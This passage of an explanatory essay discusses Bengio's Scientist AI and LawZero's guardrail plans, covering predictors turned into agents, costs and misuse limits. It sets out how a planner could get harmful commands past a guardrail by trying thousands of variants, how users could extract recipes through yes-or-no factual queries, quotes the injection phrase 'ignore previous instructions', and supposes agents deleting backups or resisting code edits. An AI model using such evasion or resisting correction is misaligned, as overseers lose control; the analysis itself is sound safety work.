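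H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the test's result and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if the engineer knew the cause. With two equally likely theories, a test that always identified the correct one would provide 1 bit.

| Test | Chance of failure if software is at fault | Chance of failure if the disk is bad | Probability of a software fault after a failure | Probability of a software fault after a success | Expected information |
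|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disk | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Restart | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% | 0.007 bits |

The calculation gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 for the new disk and 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 for the restart. The engineer would need more than 100 independent restarts to match the information expected from one run on a new disk.

Ordinary code can do this arithmetic, and the engineer can decide whether to run the test. The guardrail can also rule out informative but harmful tests, such as wiping the old disk to see whether the problem goes away. Bengio described this to 80,000 Hours as combining a user's goal of gaining information with a safety goal of not hurting anyone.

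The method can only compare theories and tests that someone has proposed. If the real cause is a faulty power supply and no one has proposed it, the result of the test on a new disk may lead the method to assign a high probability to a software fault. Scoring tests one at a time can also miss useful combinations. Suppose one theory implies that two sensors always agree and another implies that they always disagree, but each sensor on its own is equally likely to read high or low under both theories. Reading both sensors settles which theory is right, but reading only one doesn't help.

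Experiments of this kind only help the predictor if it learns from the results. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers would currently have to retrain or fine-tune it on new observations, or include those observations in the context of a question. The observations could come from anyone's actions. For example, records of what happened after other agents clicked certain buttons could teach the predictor what those buttons do.

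This answers Branwen well for slow experiments. If a laboratory test takes three weeks, a researcher can spend an hour deciding whether to approve it without losing much time. It works less well for skills that take thousands of quick trials to learn, such as controlling a robot hand. Records of other agents' trials would help, but they might not cover the mistakes a new controller would make.

Knowledge also can't make up for being unable to act quickly. In the comments on Wiblin's summary of the interview, one reader imagined two armies with equally intelligent AI systems, one that tells soldiers where to aim and another that fires the gun itself. The second army has an advantage even if both systems understand the battlefield equally well. The reader made the same point about a company that takes advice from an AI and a competitor run entirely by AI systems.

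### When a ranking becomes an action

A company could close this gap by letting code carry out whatever the predictor ranks highest. Suppose it needs to free some disk space by midnight. The predictor gives a 60% chance of success if the server compresses old logs, 97% if it deletes old backups, and 40% if someone asks an engineer for help. These numbers are advice if a person reads them. But a program could instead always run the command with the highest number, observe the result and query the predictor again. It would start by deleting the backups. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the predictor is the same one that gave a person advice.

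One objection to the 2025 paper is that the line between a predictor and an agent is much less sharp than the paper suggests. For example, a network trained to classify chess moves by quality would be playing chess as soon as people treated its outputs as moves, although nothing inside it had changed.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built on the predictor can have agency, so they put that agency in the scaffold's explicit, audited code. In the disk-space example, an auditor could read the rule "run the command most likely to free enough space" and see at once that it doesn't mention backups.

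Suppose someone changes the chess program's code to play the lowest-rated move. An honest classifier would give the same ratings as before, so the system would start losing. A network that was trying to win would have a reason to reverse its ratings to keep winning. People can therefore redirect a system built on an honest predictor by editing a line of code, but this might not work on an agent whose goals are in its weights.

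This doesn't make the combined system harmless. An auditor can see from the line "play the highest-rated move" what the program is for, but not which moves it will play or what they will lead to. If the code searches through long plans, its behaviour can be as hard to predict as any other agent's. Auditing the code helps most when it has few options and a simple rule for choosing among them. Even the guardrail has a little agency, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours, because it decides whether to release an answer, but it has only two options and one purpose.

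### From guardrail to agent

LawZero plans to start with the guardrail and build agents later. Bengio and colleagues call this strategy "anytime preparedness". It means working on quick, imperfect protections and on safer, more ambitious systems at the same time, so that something is ready whenever powerful AI arrives.

Bengio described two early experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception declined as training continued. The larger model would be more useful, but the mathematical guarantee wouldn't cover it.

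LawZero also has to show that its training doesn't make a model less capable. Bengio said LawZero has found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores therefore wouldn't show that its objective was the cause. LawZero could check by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on ordinary text for the same length of time and comparing the scores.

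For the later stage, Bengio plans to ask one network both how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely and how likely it is to cause harm. He wants to jointly train the part that chooses actions (the agent) and the part that checks them (the guardrail). If another developer trained the agent separately, it might learn which actions are more harmful than the guardrail predicts. Joint training could let LawZero stop the agent from relying on actions where the guardrail is uncertain.

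This reasoning also implies a weakness in the first stage. Bengio called a completely adversarial contest between an agent and a guardrail "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. Yet the first product is meant to check agents that other companies have trained, so LawZero will control only the guardrail. Bengio claims only that this product would reduce the risk somewhat and provide time to develop the agentic version, which he said could take years.

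The safety bound in the 2026 paper does not cover agentic scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues list safety arguments for them as future work, and LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can protect an agent, but the paper does not prove this.

Extending the argument will be hard because it relies on dangerous errors being uncoordinated, and a planner can coordinate them by searching for harmful commands that pass. Suppose the predictor used as a guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 harmful commands at random, and a harmful plan needs 20 such commands. If nobody selects the commands for their chance of passing, the whole plan gets through with probability 0.001²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. But suppose the planner can try 5,000 variants of each command, with the same error rate and independent errors. It then has a 99.3% chance of finding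 a variant that passes at each step, and an 87% chance of completing the plan.

The scaffold could count rejections and stop a planner that kept submitting harmful commands. This wouldn't help if the planner ran the same check privately before submitting anything, which is easy when one network both plans and checks. Bengio's proposed uncertainty estimates would help if they marked most of the guardrail's errors as unreliable, but they would do little about its confident errors.

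### The price of a second system

Training a guardrail that matches the agent it monitors is expensive. Bengio agreed with his interviewer at 80,000 Hours that training both would roughly double the computing cost. He also said that a guardrail might need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier condition that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent.

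Bengio estimated in the interview that hundreds of millions from governments would pay for a proof of concept, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Canada and Germany have since promised C$300 million, which fits the first estimate but is far below the second.

Several companies could share one predictor and split its cost. They would also share its blind spots, so an agent that found a gap in the guardrail at one company could use it at the others.

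The cheapest alternative is to let an agent's own model monitor it. Bengio's interviewer said Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because it did this better than less capable models. This avoids training a second model, but the monitor may share the agent's mistakes and any hidden goals. Bengio compared a dishonest monitor to a corrupt prison guard. The main reason to pay for a separate predictor is therefore its independence, and the value of that depends on how much its errors differ from the agent's.

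Running the checks takes time and money, and LawZero doesn't appear to have published figures for either. If a direct check takes 2 seconds, checking a task with 200 commands would add almost 7 minutes. Full checks, which use the explainer, would add 67 minutes if each took 20 seconds. The scaffold could give every command a direct check and run full checks only on the 5% with the least certain results, which would add 10 minutes in total. But a dangerous command that the direct check confidently rated as safe would never get a full check.

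Bengio expects greater capability to offset some of these drawbacks. He told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI should outperform an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power, because it learns causes that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it made their models better. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand his work, because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, and the only way to find out whether the advantage exists is to train a Scientist AI and test it.

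If it doesn't, someone will have to pay for safety alone. Bengio expects the first demand to come from fields where mistakes do great damage, and agreed with his interviewer that banks and armed forces might accept a less capable system if it were more reliable. He would ultimately prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems. Another commenter on Wiblin's summary thought the design would be more promising if a global ban first stopped others from building superintelligence, because the design's developers would then have time to work carefully.

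Even people who worry about AI disagree about whether building non-agentic predictors is the best use of money. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours illustrated the reasoning of many safety researchers with hypothetical numbers. If fixing the worst flaws in today's systems cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect solution could remove only 10 more percentage points. Bengio replied that the world can afford to try both. His reply is stronger if research on current systems is already well funded, because the value of the next donation depends on how much risk it would remove, not on how much the whole approach could.

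### Honest answers to malicious users

Making a predictor more accurate also makes it more useful to people who want to cause harm. An honest answer about which chemical reaction works best is as helpful to a poisoner as to a pharmacist. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore say that access to the Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that a public version would need only two limits on queries:

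- Users may ask only in "fact mode", which means in factual syntax.
- Users may not ask about the behaviour of agents, for example by asking what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD.

Another copy of the Scientist AI would enforce the limits by filtering out forbidden queries and any others likely to cause significant harm.

The limits block some easy tricks, such as asking the predictor to play an expert who gives instructions. But a user can still get a recipe by asking whether factual statements are true, such as "This reaction yields more product above 60 °C." If there are 1,024 possible combinations of temperature, pressure and timing, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the best one, provided that each question halves the possibilities and the predictor answers confidently. No single question has to look dangerous, so the filter would also have to consider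 the user's earlier questions, which the user could spread across several accounts.

The ban on asking about agents would also exclude many legitimate questions, since economists, doctors and teachers mostly want to know what people will do. An overseer can't work under the ban either, because it has to predict the behaviour of the agent it monitors. The ban therefore suits a public website, while the company or government that runs the system keeps a predictor without it. This unequal access matters because a small group could use AI to seize power, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours he now considers more likely than people losing control of AI by accident.

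The harm filter's threshold is hard to set. Suppose that answering a question about a toxin raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to only one in 100,000, because nearly everyone who asks is a doctor or a student. This is an increase of 2.3 in log-odds, so a filter with a log-odds threshold of 1 would block the answer, turning away many honest people to stop a rare attacker. A filter that allowed absolute increases of up to 0.1 percentage points would let the answer through, which might help the attacker.

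Contextualization may help against attackers who hide instructions in the text that a system reads. If a web page says "ignore previous instructions", the predictor should treat those words as something the page's author wrote, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but they haven't tested it. It would not stop a user who openly asks harmful questions.

All the limits apply only when users reach the predictor through LawZero's software. The filter and the guardrail's threshold are in the scaffold, so anyone who stole the network's weights could run the network without either, or use it to build an unguarded agent. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing this will take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

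Some of the most dangerous users may not be malicious. One commenter on Wiblin's summary hoped that people could ask a Scientist AI whether a plan for building superintelligence would end in disaster, and get a probability such as 88.5%. Another replied that many people would skip that question and ask how to build superintelligence. Others would hear the warning and go ahead anyway, because they feared that someone more reckless would build it first.
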